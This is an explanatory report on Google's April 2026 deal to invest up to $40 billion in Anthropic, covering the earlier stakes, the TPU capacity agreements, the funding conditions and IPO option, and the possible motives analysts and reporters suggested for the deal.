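# Google as Rival and Backer of Anthropic: The April 2026 Investment of up to $40 Billion

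## Google and Anthropic before April 2026

Anthropic is an artificial intelligence company based in San Francisco that makes the Claude family of models. Seven co-founders started it in 2021. Google, a subsidiary of Alphabet, makes a competing family of models called Gemini. It also owns a large stake in Anthropic and rents it much of the computing power that Claude runs on. Bloomberg's *Google Plans to Invest Up to $40 Billion in Anthropic* (2026) called the companies "at once partners and rivals". On 24 April 2026, Anthropic announced that Google would invest $10 billion immediately and up to $30 billion more if Anthropic met performance targets.

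The arrangement was more than three years old by then, and it has continued since Anthropic went public. When Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, Google held 13.4% of the company and had invested about $23 billion, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*.

### The two companies

Anthropic sells Claude as a subscription, which covers a chatbot and a programming tool called Claude Code, and as a metered service that other firms build into their own software. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors are legally required to weigh shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a late version of its prospectus, gives that purpose as developing advanced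 AI responsibly and for humanity's long-term benefit.

Google is far larger and more varied than Anthropic, and is best known for its search engine. It builds the Gemini AI models, rents computing to other firms through Google Cloud, and designs some of the chips used for both. Google Cloud sells both Gemini and Anthropic's Claude on a platform called Vertex AI. A bank that wants an AI model can therefore buy either one from Google, which keeps a fee when it sells Claude. The bank can also buy Claude directly from Anthropic, though the model may still run on Google's chips. Amazon is in much the same position, with its own cloud, chips and models (called Nova), and a large holding in Anthropic.

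### Frontier models and the computing behind them

The AI industry calls the most capable general-purpose models at a given time "frontier models". These include Claude, Gemini and the GPT models of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Each is a neural network, a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. To train one, engineers feed it enormous amounts of text, have it predict each next fragment of a word (a "token"), and adjust all the parameters slightly whenever the prediction is wrong.

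A common rule of thumb is that training a model takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token of text. For example, a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would need about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. A chip that sustains 400 trillion operations a second would take about 475 years to finish, and ten thousand such chips would take about seventeen days. Companies do not disclose the size of their best models, but few people in the field would guess that they are smaller than this.

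Running a finished model takes much less computation per token than training it, roughly two operations per parameter, but the computation continues for as long as customers use the model. Each token in an answer requires another pass through the network, and using the model to work on software for hours generates far more tokens than asking it for a recipe. A company like Anthropic therefore needs chips to train its next model while it serves the current one, and the two uses compete for chips when customers arrive faster than expected.

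AI companies mostly rent this capacity from cloud providers, which own data centres full of computers and charge for their use by the hour or under contracts that run for years. Ardalis' *Claude Throttling and the Cloud*, written from a software developer's point of view, explains that renting appeals to customers because they pay for what they use and get more whenever demand jumps. This works well for ordinary computing, where the provider can keep machines in reserve, but badly for AI chips when every large customer wants more of them at once.

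Most of the AI industry uses graphics processing units (GPUs), which the American company Nvidia designs. GPUs were first made to draw video-game images, but they do thousands of small calculations at once, which is also what neural networks need. Google designed its alternative, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), to multiply large grids of numbers, which is most of the work inside a neural network. It gave up some of the GPU's flexibility to do that job more cheaply. Nvidia sells GPUs to any buyer, and every big cloud provider rents them out, whereas Google has mostly kept TPUs for itself and its cloud customers. Software written for one kind of chip needs rework to run well on the other, so customers who have already done that work have a reason to stay with the chip they switched to.

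Companies measure their largest computing deals by how much power the data centres can draw, in gigawatts. A gigawatt is a billion watts, about the output of a big nuclear reactor. Chips change every year or two, so a count of chips is a poor measure of capacity, and the power supply often limits what a company can build. Newsio's *Google and Anthropic announce cloud deal worth tens of billions of dollars* (2025) cites industry estimates of about $50 billion for a one-gigawatt data centre, including some $35 billion for chips. These costs explain why an AI company with fast-growing sales may still need a very wealthy investor.

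### Google's investments from 2023 to 2025

On 3 February 2023 Anthropic (2023) announced that it had chosen Google Cloud as its cloud provider and would train and run its models on Google's GPU and TPU clusters. The announcement did not mention an investment, but the Financial Times reported that Google had put about $300 million into Anthropic for a stake of roughly 10%. The newspaper dated the payment to late 2022, according to DatacenterDynamics' *Google invested $300m in AI firm Anthropic, gains it as cloud customer*. The investment is usually dated to 2023 because that is when it became public.

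Google's investment in Anthropic came with a computing contract from the start. It is less clear whether that contract was exclusive. DatacenterDynamics said it was, while SiliconANGLE's *Google invests $300M in generative AI startup Anthropic as competition looms* (2023) describes Google Cloud only as a "preferred provider". The SiliconANGLE description fits better with the large cloud deal Anthropic signed with Amazon within the year.

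Google's first investment illustrates how investors value a private company. The pre-money valuation is what the buyer and the company agree the business is worth before the new cash arrives, and the post-money valuation adds that cash. The buyer's share is the investment divided by the post-money valuation. If $300 million bought exactly 10%, the company was worth $3 billion post-money and $2.7 billion pre-money. Mollman (2023), in *Google is investing $300M in an OpenAI challenger*, repeated both the 10% figure and a possible valuation of roughly $5 billion, at which $300 million buys only 6%. Either at least one of these figures was imprecise, or they described different transactions. The 10% is best read as a newspaper's approximation.

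In May 2023 Google joined other investors in a $450 million round, which SmartAsset lists as Anthropic's Series C (start-ups label successive funding rounds by letter). That autumn the Wall Street Journal reported that Google would invest $2 billion. *Anthropic Cultivates Alternatives*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives the split as $500 million up front and $1.5 billion over an unspecified period. In return Anthropic agreed to use Google's cloud infrastructure. Weeks earlier Amazon had announced a multibillion-dollar partnership under which Anthropic would train new models on Amazon's cloud, so both companies were now Anthropic's shareholders and its cloud suppliers.

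Google kept the size of its holding secret until March 2025, when the New York Times obtained documents that Anthropic had submitted in an antitrust case against Google. Gruber (2026) quotes the newspaper's report that Google owned 14% of Anthropic, could not own more than 15%, and had no voting rights. DatacenterDynamics' *Google owns 14 percent of generative AI business Anthropic* reports from the same filings that Google had invested more than $3 billion over several rounds and was due to invest another $750 million in September 2025 as convertible debt, a loan that can later turn into shares. The $300 million and $2 billion investments account for most of the $3 billion, leaving at least $700 million from other rounds.

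These court documents are the best evidence on Google's position before the April 2026 deal, and nearly every later report relies on them, but they were a year old by then. Anthropic sold many new shares during that year, which reduced the percentage held by existing shareholders who did not buy more. KSL's *Factbox-From Amazon to Google, the deep-pocketed investors in Anthropic*, a Reuters list, reports that Anthropic raised $13 billion at a valuation of $183 billion in September 2025 and then $30 billion at $380 billion in a round that closed in February 2026. A shareholder with 14% who bought nothing in either round would have ended up with about 12%. Google also had a convertible loan, which would increase its stake if converted into shares. Nolan (2026), in *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic*, still gave a figure of roughly 14% in June 2026. That may have been close,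 but nobody outside the companies had an updated figure until the prospectus.

The $380 billion valuation in that list is post-money, meaning it includes the $30 billion of new cash. The pre-money valuation is $350 billion. Bloomberg reported Google's April investment at the $350 billion valuation, while Tech Newsday's *Google to invest up to $40B in Anthropic* (2026) used $380 billion.

### The October 2025 agreement for a million TPUs

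Until the autumn of 2025, Google's dealings with Anthropic were large for a start-up but small for Google. On 23 October 2025, the two companies announced a much larger contract. Google Cloud (2025) said that Anthropic would have access to up to one million TPUs, worth tens of billions of dollars, with well over a gigawatt of capacity coming online in 2026. For a million chips, that is more than a kilowatt each, including cooling and networking. Neither company published the length of the contract or a minimum purchase, and "up to" allowed for far fewer than a million chips.

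Both companies explained the choice by price-performance, meaning the amount of useful computing per dollar, and by Anthropic's experience with the chips. Anthropic had been using TPUs since 2023, so it had already adapted its software to them. It also already ran its models on competing chips, which gave it some basis for the comparison, although praise for a supplier is expected in a press release.

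When Anthropic announced a deal with Google in *Expanding our use of Google Cloud TPUs and Services*, it described a strategy of spreading its work across Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and Nvidia's GPUs. It also called Amazon its "primary training partner and cloud provider". Amazon was then building Anthropic a cluster of hundreds of thousands of chips under the name Project Rainier. At the time, Amazon had invested about $8 billion in Anthropic and Google about $3 billion, according to Parameter's *Google and Anthropic announce multi-billion dollar AI chip partnership*. Google was behind Amazon as both a supplier and an investor, and had room to expand both roles.

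Anthropic said it wanted so much capacity to meet customer demand. It had more than 300,000 business customers, and the number spending at a rate above $100,000 a year had grown nearly sevenfold in twelve months.

### Too many customers for the chips

Demand then grew faster than planned. Anthropic's annualized revenue, which scales a recent short period up to a full year, was about $7 billion in October 2025, according to Parameter, and above $30 billion in April 2026, according to Tech Newsday. The accounts in the prospectus support the April figure, though annualized revenue can make a company look stronger than it is after one good month. Forge Global's *Anthropic upcoming IPO news*, drawing on a draft that Reuters reviewed, puts revenue for all of 2025 at almost $4.6 billion. Revenue for the first six months of 2026 was $16.286 billion, as EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic S-1 Shows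 Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026).

Nolan credits much of the growth to Claude Code, a programming tool that uses a lot of computing power per customer. The Letter Two's *Anthropic's Demand Problem Is a Good Problem—Until It Isn't* (2026) names Anthropic's public quarrel with the US Department of Defense as one cause of the surge in March. That month Claude passed ChatGPT at the top of the app charts, and Anthropic said more than a million people a day were signing up, according to Newswav's *Anthropic throttles Claude as demand for ChatGPT rival surges*.

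Anthropic's service showed signs of strain in March 2026. The Claude website was up 98.92% of the time in the thirty days to 9 March, according to a figure from Anthropic's status page reproduced in Conffab's *Is the AI Compute Crunch Here?* (2026). That meant nearly eight hours of disruption in a month, for a product that businesses had begun to build into their working day. On 26 March Anthropic reduced how much subscribers and free users could do in a five-hour session during peak hours. Thariq Shihipar, a member of its technical staff, wrote that about 7% of users would hit limits they had not met before, and advised people to move heavy background jobs to quieter times.

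Not every complaint about Claude that spring is evidence of a chip shortage. When programmers complained that Claude Code had got worse, Anthropic published a post, the day before the Google deal, attributing the decline to three engineering mistakes of its own. Fortune (2026) reported that the admission would probably feed existing speculation about a computing shortage, and listed the outages, the peak-hour caps and the release of Mythos, a new and larger model, to only a select group of large firms. Anthropic presented the limited Mythos release as caution, and software faults can also cause outages. The caps are stronger evidence of a shortage, because Shihipar said their purpose was to manage growing demand, and a company with spare chips has no reason to turn away paying customers at peak hours. Anthropic also acknowledged "inevitable strain" on its infrastructure, as quoted by Tech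 Newsday.

More money could not have fixed this in a week. The gigawatt from the October agreement was due over the course of 2026. Early in April, Anthropic arranged for about five gigawatts more through Google and Broadcom, a chip company that works with Google on TPUs, but that capacity would only start to come online in 2027. In a letter to shareholders that month, which Axios mentions in *Google's $40B Anthropic move is Big Tech's latest huge AI bet*, OpenAI boasted of its computing advantage over Anthropic and said it expected to reach 30 gigawatts by 2030.

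## What Google agreed to pay, and on what conditions

Google and Anthropic signed their agreement in March 2026, the month Anthropic began limiting Claude at peak hours. Anthropic announced the agreement on 24 April but did not disclose the detailed terms until 26 October, when it filed its prospectus, the document a company must give the US Securities and Exchange Commission before it sells shares to the public.

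Anthropic's two descriptions of the deal, six months apart, appear to differ by $10 billion. In April it said Google would invest $10 billion at once and up to $30 billion later. In October it said it had received $10 billion and that up to $20 billion was still available, none of which it had drawn by 30 June. The difference has a likely explanation, though it has to be pieced together.

### March and April 2026

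Google and another supplier, Broadcom, both signed agreements with Anthropic in March. Broadcom agreed to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion, solely to cover the rent that an Anthropic subsidiary owes Broadcom for equipment. According to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026), that contract took effect on 31 March. Early in April, Anthropic announced new TPU capacity from Google and Broadcom. Amazon announced its own investment in the week of 20 April, and Anthropic made the Google deal public that Friday.

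Google announced its investment "days after" Amazon, as Axios reported, but signed its agreement first. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) dates Google's agreement to March and Amazon's to April, based on the prospectus. Google therefore cannot have been responding to a deal Amazon had already signed, though each company may well have known the other was negotiating.

Anthropic said on 24 April that Google would invest the first $10 billion in cash at a valuation of $350 billion, and the rest if performance targets were met. Google would also help Anthropic expand its computing capacity, by five gigawatts according to Axios.

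The new deal and the existing arrangement with Broadcom most likely provide five gigawatts in total, not ten. The capacity is easy to count twice because Axios treated the five gigawatts as part of the new deal but also reported that this deal expanded the Broadcom arrangement. When Anthropic (2026) listed its recent computing agreements on 28 May, it gave a single figure of five gigawatts for Google and Broadcom together.

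The capacity is also separate from the $40 billion. Anthropic pays for it under other contracts, which require minimum spending. At the industry estimate of about $50 billion per gigawatt, five gigawatts of data centres would cost about $250 billion to build, and Google's full investment would cover less than a fifth of that.

### Why some outlets wrote $380 billion

Bloomberg reported a valuation of $350 billion, which was Anthropic's pre-money valuation in its Series G round, which closed in February. Some other outlets reported the post-money valuation of $380 billion. Anthropic used the larger figure in the headline of its Series G announcement, so a reporter looking up the latest valuation in April would have found that number first.

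Google's stake depends slightly on whether Anthropic was valued at $350 billion or $380 billion before the investment. By April, Anthropic already had the $30 billion it raised in February. If Google bought in at $350 billion, its $10 billion paid for 10/360 of the company, or 2.8%, at a share price about 8% below what the February investors had paid. If Google paid the February share price, Anthropic was worth $380 billion before Google's cash arrived and $390 billion after, and Google got 2.6%. Google's shares are called Series G-2, which suggests an extension of the February round at the same price. In that case, $350 billion is the valuation used to set the February share price, and the outlets that wrote $380 billion were closer to what Anthropic was worth when Google bought.

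Both figures were soon out of date, because investors in the next round, announced five weeks later, valued Anthropic at $965 billion. The March signing helps explain why Google paid a price set in February, but it can't be the only reason, because Amazon bought the same series of shares under an agreement signed in April.

### How the later money works

According to Zinner, Google bought about $10.0 billion of Series G-2 non-voting preferred shares up front. Preferred shares usually rank ahead of common shares if a company fails or is sold, and they normally turn into common shares when the company lists on a stock exchange.

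The rest is a financing facility, meaning money that Google has agreed to provide later, on request, if certain conditions are met. Zinner's account of it is the most detailed, but it appeared in a newsletter that lists a "Beacon Bot" as co-author, so it needs checking against a firmer source, such as Alphabet's *Form 10-Q* (2026), the company's quarterly report to regulators for the period to 30 June. In that report, Alphabet disclosed $20.0 billion of future funding for one unnamed private company, payable in several tranches that depend on "operational and financial milestones through 2030". The amount, end date and type of condition match Zinner's description of the Anthropic facility, and it is hard to think of another candidate.

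The contract gives both companies more choice over the later money than the April announcement did, which implied that Google would invest once Anthropic hit its targets. Anthropic can request money at any time until December 2030, but it doesn't have to. To receive it, Anthropic must meet targets for its revenue over the preceding twelve months and satisfy conditions under certain computing agreements with third parties. Even then, Google can defer the money that depends on the revenue targets.

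Anthropic said in the prospectus that it had historically exceeded the revenue targets, but the facility runs for more than four years and the targets may well rise over that time.

The twelve-month measure is stricter than the annualized revenue that Anthropic usually publicizes. In May 2026 Anthropic put its annualized revenue above $47 billion. Its actual revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and almost $4.6 billion in all of 2025, so the total for the twelve months to 30 June was between about $16 billion and $21 billion, less than half the annualized figure.

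Because the measure is a twelve-month total, Anthropic could meet a rising target for some time after its growth stalled. Its revenue for the nine months to 30 September was $33.2 billion, a figure that also appears in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option and TPU Use* (2026). Subtracting the first half leaves about $17 billion for the third quarter. If quarterly revenue then stayed flat, the twelve-month total would still climb to about $68 billion by the middle of 2027, as $17 billion quarters replaced smaller ones. A fall in revenue would eventually lower the total, and Google's money would then become hardest to get just as other investors were also losing interest.

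The condition about computing agreements is vaguer because Zinner does not name the third parties. Broadcom's equipment lease is an obvious candidate, since Broadcom signed its financing for that lease in the same month. Rijo also describes the suppliers' financing in general as depending partly on how many chips arrive, which would also fit Alphabet's phrase "operational milestones". If Broadcom is the third party, Google has some influence over the condition, because Google designs the chips that Broadcom helps to make. This evidence is too weak to show who would be at fault if Anthropic missed such a milestone.

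Google's right to defer is the term that could most weaken the facility, and it is open to two interpretations. Zinner reports that Google can defer funding tied to the revenue targets, and gives no limit on how long it may wait. Rijo's summary of the exhibits says Google "can tie" $30 billion to revenue targets, which suggests the targets apply only if Google invokes them. Both descriptions would fit a rule that lets Google withhold money Anthropic requests until revenue reaches the target. Under that rule, Anthropic would still get the money if it kept growing, though perhaps late.

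Google probably cannot defer payment even after Anthropic has met a target. An investor who could always wait would have no need to negotiate targets, and Alphabet counts the full $20 billion among its funding commitments. If Google could still defer, the facility would be worth much less to Anthropic.

Google's later payments do not have to become shares immediately. Alphabet describes the funding as "notes receivable or equity", meaning loans or shares. Zinner reports that if the cap on Google's ownership prevents any of the money from becoming shares, that amount remains an interest-free loan, so Anthropic would still owe the principal.

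### What Anthropic blacked out

Anthropic published the contracts as exhibits to the prospectus, with large parts of the commercial agreements blacked out. According to Rijo, the redacted details include the revenue targets tied to Google's funding, the units of capacity tied to Amazon's, the price of a pod of chips and several of the prices at which loans convert into shares. US rules allow a company to withhold contract details that it treats as private or confidential if they are not material, which roughly means that they would not change a reasonable investor's decision.

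Anthropic can fairly argue that the revenue targets are not material to someone buying its shares, since it says it has been beating them and has many other sources of money. But they are the most important numbers in the contract for judging how conditional Google's promise was. By the summer of 2026, Anthropic would have been almost sure to meet a target of $10 billion in yearly revenue, while a target of $100 billion would have made the facility depend on several more years of growth.

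The conversion prices have not been disclosed, but Alphabet's accounts suggest that Google cannot invest the $20 billion at February's share price whenever it likes. Alphabet treats the commitment as an equity derivative, a contract whose value depends on the price of a company's shares, and has to estimate that value every quarter. The right to invest at February's price would be very valuable to Google, yet at 30 June Alphabet recorded a liability of $457 million and no asset.

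By then new investors had paid more than twice the February price for Anthropic's shares. A right to buy $20 billion of them at the old price would have been worth many billions to Google, even allowing for the chance that Anthropic would miss its milestones. A liability equal to about 2% of the commitment fits much better with a contract under which later money buys shares at close to their current value. This is an inference from one line of Alphabet's accounts, but it's a fairly strong one. It means any bargain in the April deal lay in the first $10 billion.

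### The option to buy shares at the IPO

The March terms also gave Google an option to buy up to $10 billion of Class N common stock at Anthropic's initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of stock to the public. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), Class N shares have the same rights as the Class A shares that the public buys, except on voting and conversion. Class N shares carry no vote unless the law requires one, and they generally convert to Class A shares when the holder sells them to an unrelated buyer.

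Google's option let it buy shares at the IPO price, whereas most share options fix a price in advance and become valuable if the shares rise. The option therefore guaranteed Google a place in the sale but gave it no discount. Every dollar Google spent on these shares would reduce the financing facility by a dollar.

Google used the option in November. Anthropic's filing of 2 November did not report that Google had used it. By the amended filing of 10 November, Google and six other technology companies had agreed to buy Class N shares in a private placement, a sale to chosen buyers held alongside the public offering. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Names Seven Buyers for Conditional $26 Billion Placement* (2026) noted that Google's purchase would partly fund obligations it had already taken on.

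The sale closed on 20 November. Anthropic (2026) announced that the seven companies had bought 313,253,007 Class N shares at $83 each, for about $26.0 billion, but did not say how much each had bought. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, cites the final prospectus and puts Google's purchase at about $10 billion. At $83 each, that is about 120 million shares. That price was above the $70 to $78 range that Anthropic had given investors ten days earlier. At $70, $10 billion would have bought about 143 million shares.

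The purchase reduced the facility from $20 billion to $10 billion. It did not increase the total Google had promised, so adding it to the $40 billion would count it twice. AMD, another chip supplier, similarly paid $2.5 billion that counted against an earlier promise of up to $5 billion. Almost half of the $26 billion placement was therefore money Anthropic had already disclosed as conditional financing.

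Even so, the purchase gave Anthropic $10 billion in cash. Otherwise, Anthropic would have had to meet revenue targets and computing conditions to get that money, and Google could have deferred some of it. Google paid the same price per share as the public, and the purchase reduced its remaining commitment by $10 billion.

### From $40 billion to $20 billion

In October, the most that Google could still be asked for was $20 billion in total. The $10 billion option did not add to the $20 billion facility, because Google's purchases under the option came out of the facility. Adding the two gives $30 billion, the same amount of later money that Anthropic announced in April, but it counts the option twice.

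A better explanation is that Google had already paid $10 billion of the $30 billion in May. Anthropic raised $65 billion that month in its Series H round, including $15 billion of "previously committed investments from hyperscalers" (the largest cloud companies). Anthropic said $5 billion of this came from Amazon but did not say who supplied the other $10 billion. If Google did, its remaining commitment would have fallen from $30 billion to $20 billion, matching the $20.0 billion Alphabet reported at the end of June.

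Amazon's investment worked the same way, at half the size of Google's. According to EconoTimes, Amazon disclosed that its $5 billion purchase in Series H left $15 billion available under a facility capped at $20 billion. The purchase, made in the May round, therefore counted toward the sum Amazon had promised in April.

Alphabet's cash flows also suggest that $20 billion, rather than $10 billion, went to Anthropic in the first half of 2026. In those six months Alphabet spent $22.1 billion on securities that do not trade on a public market, mostly stakes in private companies, compared with $2.3 billion in the first half of 2025. If $20 billion went to Anthropic, Alphabet spent about $2 billion on other such securities, close to the previous year's level. If only $10 billion did, it spent about $12 billion on others, which is possible for a company of its size but seems unlikely.

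This explanation also accounts for the $30 billion in Rijo's article. Rijo was summarizing the contracts, which would show the sum Google promised at signing, while Zinner was describing what remained when Anthropic wrote the prospectus.

Lichtenberg reported at the time of the listing that Google had invested about $23 billion in Anthropic, but this figure doesn't show whether Google invested $10 billion in Series H. About $3 billion from before 2026, $10 billion of Series G-2 shares and $10 billion in Series H add up to $23 billion, but so does the sum with the IPO purchase in place of Series H.

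Google therefore very likely took part in Series H, but this is not established. Microsoft is also a hyperscaler and a shareholder in Anthropic, and it could have supplied some of the unattributed $10 billion, but that would not explain the fall in Google's commitment. It is unclear whether Anthropic had to meet any revenue target to receive the money in May. Zinner's statement that the facility was undrawn at 30 June suggests that the purchase replaced part of the facility, as the IPO purchase later did, and did not count as a draw on it.

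The table sets out the position after the IPO closed, on the assumption that Google did supply the $10 billion in May.

| Part of the $40 billion | Amount | Status | Condition | Who controls the condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series G-2 preferred shares | About $10 billion | Paid by 30 June 2026 | None remaining | No one |
| Series H shares | $10 billion (inferred) | Paid in May 2026 | Not public | Unknown |
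| Class N shares at the IPO price | About $10 billion | Paid on 20 November 2026 | Anthropic completes an IPO | Anthropic and the investors who buy |
| | | | Google uses its option | Google |
| Remaining facility | Up to $10 billion | Available until December 2030 | Anthropic requests the money | Anthropic |
| | | | Revenue over twelve months reaches the targets | Anthropic and its customers |
| | | | Third-party computing agreements meet set conditions | Anthropic and its suppliers |
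| | | | Google does not defer the part tied to revenue | Google |

By this calculation, Google had paid about $30 billion of the $40 billion within seven months of the announcement, and Anthropic had not drawn on the facility. The conditions emphasized in April seem to have done little to hold back the money. Google paid $20 billion of the supposedly conditional $30 billion by buying shares when Anthropic was selling them to other investors anyway. If someone else supplied the unattributed money in Series H, Google had paid about $20 billion, and the remaining gap between the April and October figures is unexplained.

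Either way, $10 billion of the facility was left after the IPO. Anthropic may never ask for it. The company expected to keep about $117 billion from the share sales that closed on 20 November, according to Zinner, so Google's remaining money would add less than a tenth. It could matter more by 2029 or 2030 if Anthropic has spent the IPO money on computing and its revenue is still high enough to meet the targets.

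## How the companies, analysts and press explained the deal

The contracts in the prospectus detail what Google would pay and when, but they don't give its reasons. Google's executives have said little about them either. Alphabet held an earnings call on 29 April 2026, five days after Anthropic announced the investment, and nobody mentioned Anthropic by name, according to the official transcript, *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026).

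Journalists, analysts and, to some extent, Google's own managers have offered five explanations, most of which could be true at once. Google may be securing a large customer for its chips and cloud services. It may be making a financial investment that also protects it if Gemini falls behind. It may want OpenAI to have a strong rival, and want that rival not to depend wholly on Amazon. Critics add that Google is strengthening a competitor, and that the money is circular, which makes demand for AI look larger than it is.

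### What Google and Anthropic said

Anthropic said in April that Google's money would support a large expansion of its computing capacity, which was then in short supply. In its prospectus, Anthropic described the holders of its non-voting Class N shares as "primarily strategic business partners", a phrase that covers Google but does not specify the strategy.

Anthropic did not explain why it took so much money from a competitor. The News' *Google to invest up to $40bn in AI rival Anthropic* (2026) cited media reports that venture capital firms had also offered to invest, at valuations of up to $800 billion, more than twice the valuation Google got. Some of those offers may have come after Google signed in March. Anthropic may also have preferred Google simply because it has TPUs to rent out, which venture capital firms do not.

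Google gave its fullest public reasoning before the deal became public. On 15 April Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, interviewed Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud. Google had signed the agreement in March, so Kurian probably knew about it, though Thompson probably did not. In *An Interview with Google Cloud CEO Thomas Kurian About the Agentic Moment*, Thompson asked whether it was still a win for Google if Anthropic took deals from Gemini.

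Kurian did not answer yes or no, but said Google earns money from many layers of its technology. Some AI labs that rent TPUs also use Gemini, and others also buy Google's security software. He said most of the large labs are customers in some way, and their payments help fund Google's own research. "We don't see it as a zero sum," he said, meaning that a gain for Anthropic need not be an equal loss for Google.

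This is a good argument for selling chips to a competitor, but it would apply just as well if Google owned no shares in the competitor.

On the April earnings call, Justin Post of Bank of America asked about profit margins on "these $100 billion deals" with AI companies, and asked again when the first answers did not cover them. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, replied that he had "nothing to comment on any specific contracts". He added that Google allocates scarce chips by return on invested capital, which is a project's yearly profit divided by the money invested in it. Earlier in the call he had named the AI lab Thinking Machines, the trading firm Hudson River Trading and the robot maker Boston Dynamics as TPU customers, but he did not name Anthropic.

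In July, Pichai defended Google's plan to relieve a shortage of data-centre capacity by renting some from other companies at a high price. StatementDog's *Google (GOOG) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a transcript on a Chinese-language investment site, records him saying that Google Cloud had some "very, very large customers" and wanted to support them "through this extraordinary moment". He argued that a costly six-month arrangement was worth it if it secured a profitable contract lasting years. Anthropic fits this description well, though other customers may too.

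On the same call he said Google was continuing its "strategy of investing in promising companies and internal efforts". His examples were Waymo, Wing and Isomorphic Labs, which all belong to the Alphabet group, so the remark does not clearly explain the Anthropic stake.

Google has explained why it sells chips to competitors, but not why it also wanted shares, why it was willing to invest as much as $40 billion, or what it expects to happen to the investment if Gemini succeeds.

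### The first headlines

Reporters started from the few facts that Anthropic released on 24 April, and their accounts differed mostly in emphasis. Bloomberg called the companies "at once partners and rivals" in its opening sentence and described the investment as strengthening their relationship. The News put "AI rival" in its headline. Its article, which had a Reuters photograph and no named reporter, probably drew on a Reuters story.

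CNBC wrote in its headline that the "search giant spreads its AI bets". *Google to invest up to $40 billion in Anthropic*, a summary of the CNBC report by the Mexican university UDLAP's Observatorio Global, repeats the wording. The word "bets" makes the deal look like ordinary prudence rather than the puzzle that the word "rival" suggests.

Axios focused more on computing. It discussed the deal alongside OpenAI's boasts about its own capacity, and quoted OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman, who had told reporters the day before that "we are moving to a compute-powered economy". Three days after the announcement, *Anthropic Draws Google's $40B Bet in Latest AI Megadeal* (Ticong, 2026), published on the trade site TechRepublic, similarly described a fundraising story that was turning into an infrastructure story.

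A company can be both a partner and a competitor of another, as Samsung is when it makes screens for Apple's phones and sells phones that compete with them. Google's position is more complicated because it is Anthropic's supplier, shareholder and competitor, and the same event can help it in one role and hurt it in another.

Whether Claude's success is good for Google depends a lot on whose customers Claude is taking. If a bank drops Gemini for Claude, Google loses the profit it would have made on Gemini. It gets some of this back in rent if Claude runs on TPUs, in a fee if the bank buys Claude through Google Cloud, and in the value of its Anthropic shares. If the bank would otherwise have chosen OpenAI, Google loses nothing and still collects the rent, the fee and the gain on the shares.

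### A large customer for chips and cloud

Kurian's interview contains the best case for seeing the deal as a way to secure a customer. Designing a chip is expensive, and it costs about the same however many Google makes. Outside customers raise the volume, and Kurian said a bigger buyer gets better terms from manufacturers and other suppliers. This also lowers the cost of the TPUs Google uses for Search and Gemini.

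He also pointed out that people use chatbots when they are awake, so a company that made TPUs only for itself would leave many idle at night. Suppose a chip costs $24 a day to own, whether or not anybody uses it. If Google's own users keep it busy for 16 hours, each useful hour costs $1.50. If outside customers rent it for the other eight, each hour costs $1. This argument applies best to customers who can run their work at any time. Anthropic can train models at night, but its users are also most active during the working day.

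Pichai made a similar point about scale in April, saying that selling TPUs helps Google invest in the next generation of them. Kurian gave another reason for Google to build models as well as sell chips. "You need a large lab in-house to really build an amazing chip," he said in the Financial Times' *Google banks on AI edge to catch up to cloud rivals*. On this view, Google DeepMind, the company's AI lab, helps improve TPUs, which customers such as Anthropic help make cheaper.

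None of this requires Google to buy shares, but Anthropic wanted more computing than its revenue could pay for. An investment lets such a customer commit to years of capacity it could not otherwise afford, and may persuade it to choose Google rather than a competitor. UDLAP Observatorio Global says technology giants put in tens of billions of dollars and get both shares and long-term cloud revenue in return.

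People who find this explanation convincing have to show that Google makes a good profit on Anthropic's business after paying for the chips and buildings, and that Anthropic would have bought less from Google without the investment. If Anthropic would have signed the same contracts anyway, the $40 billion needs another explanation.

### An investment and a hedge

CNBC's "bets" headline suggests a simpler motive: Google thought Anthropic's shares would go up. According to The News, Anthropic's annualized revenue had more than tripled in about four months. Google also knew more than most investors because, as a supplier, it could see at least part of Anthropic's demand for chips before the public could.

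A hedge is slightly different. It is an investment that pays off when something else you own does badly, as fire insurance does. If customers prefer Claude to Gemini, Google's AI business suffers but its Anthropic shares should rise. Axios ended its report with a similar point about all the large suppliers, predicting that they would "keep betting on different labs to succeed until the race is over".

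Investors, at least, had doubts about Gemini. On the July call, Doug Anmuth of JPMorgan asked how confident Pichai was that Gemini could stay among the best models, and how Google would close the gap in coding. Ross Sandler of Barclays asked how Google could release models faster. Both men analyse shares for banks, and their questions are investment commentary rather than technical assessments of Gemini. Pichai conceded that Google needed to improve at coding, and said it would need Gemini 4, a much larger model then in training, to compete at the next frontier.

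Google has not called its Anthropic stake a hedge, but that is weak evidence against the idea, because an executive who did so would be admitting that Gemini might lose.

With 13.4% of Anthropic, Google gets back about $13 billion for every $100 billion of value that moves from Gemini to Claude. The stake is therefore a weak hedge if Claude grows only by taking Gemini's customers. It is a much better hedge if Claude also creates new markets or takes customers from OpenAI, because Anthropic can then gain far more than Google loses.

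The explanation therefore depends on what Google's shares in Anthropic are worth compared with what it paid, whether they would hold their value if Gemini did badly, and whether Google could sell them. The shares would not protect Google against a general fall in demand for AI, which would hurt Gemini, Google Cloud and Anthropic together.

### OpenAI and Amazon

Another explanation is that Google had reason to worry about who would supply and sell Claude if it did not. This explanation has fewer named supporters than the others, and the press mostly implied it by describing cloud companies competing for Anthropic's business. Ticong wrote of "cloud giants competing to supply the fuel behind Claude", and UDLAP Observatorio Global described large cloud companies competing to anchor Anthropic's work on their systems.

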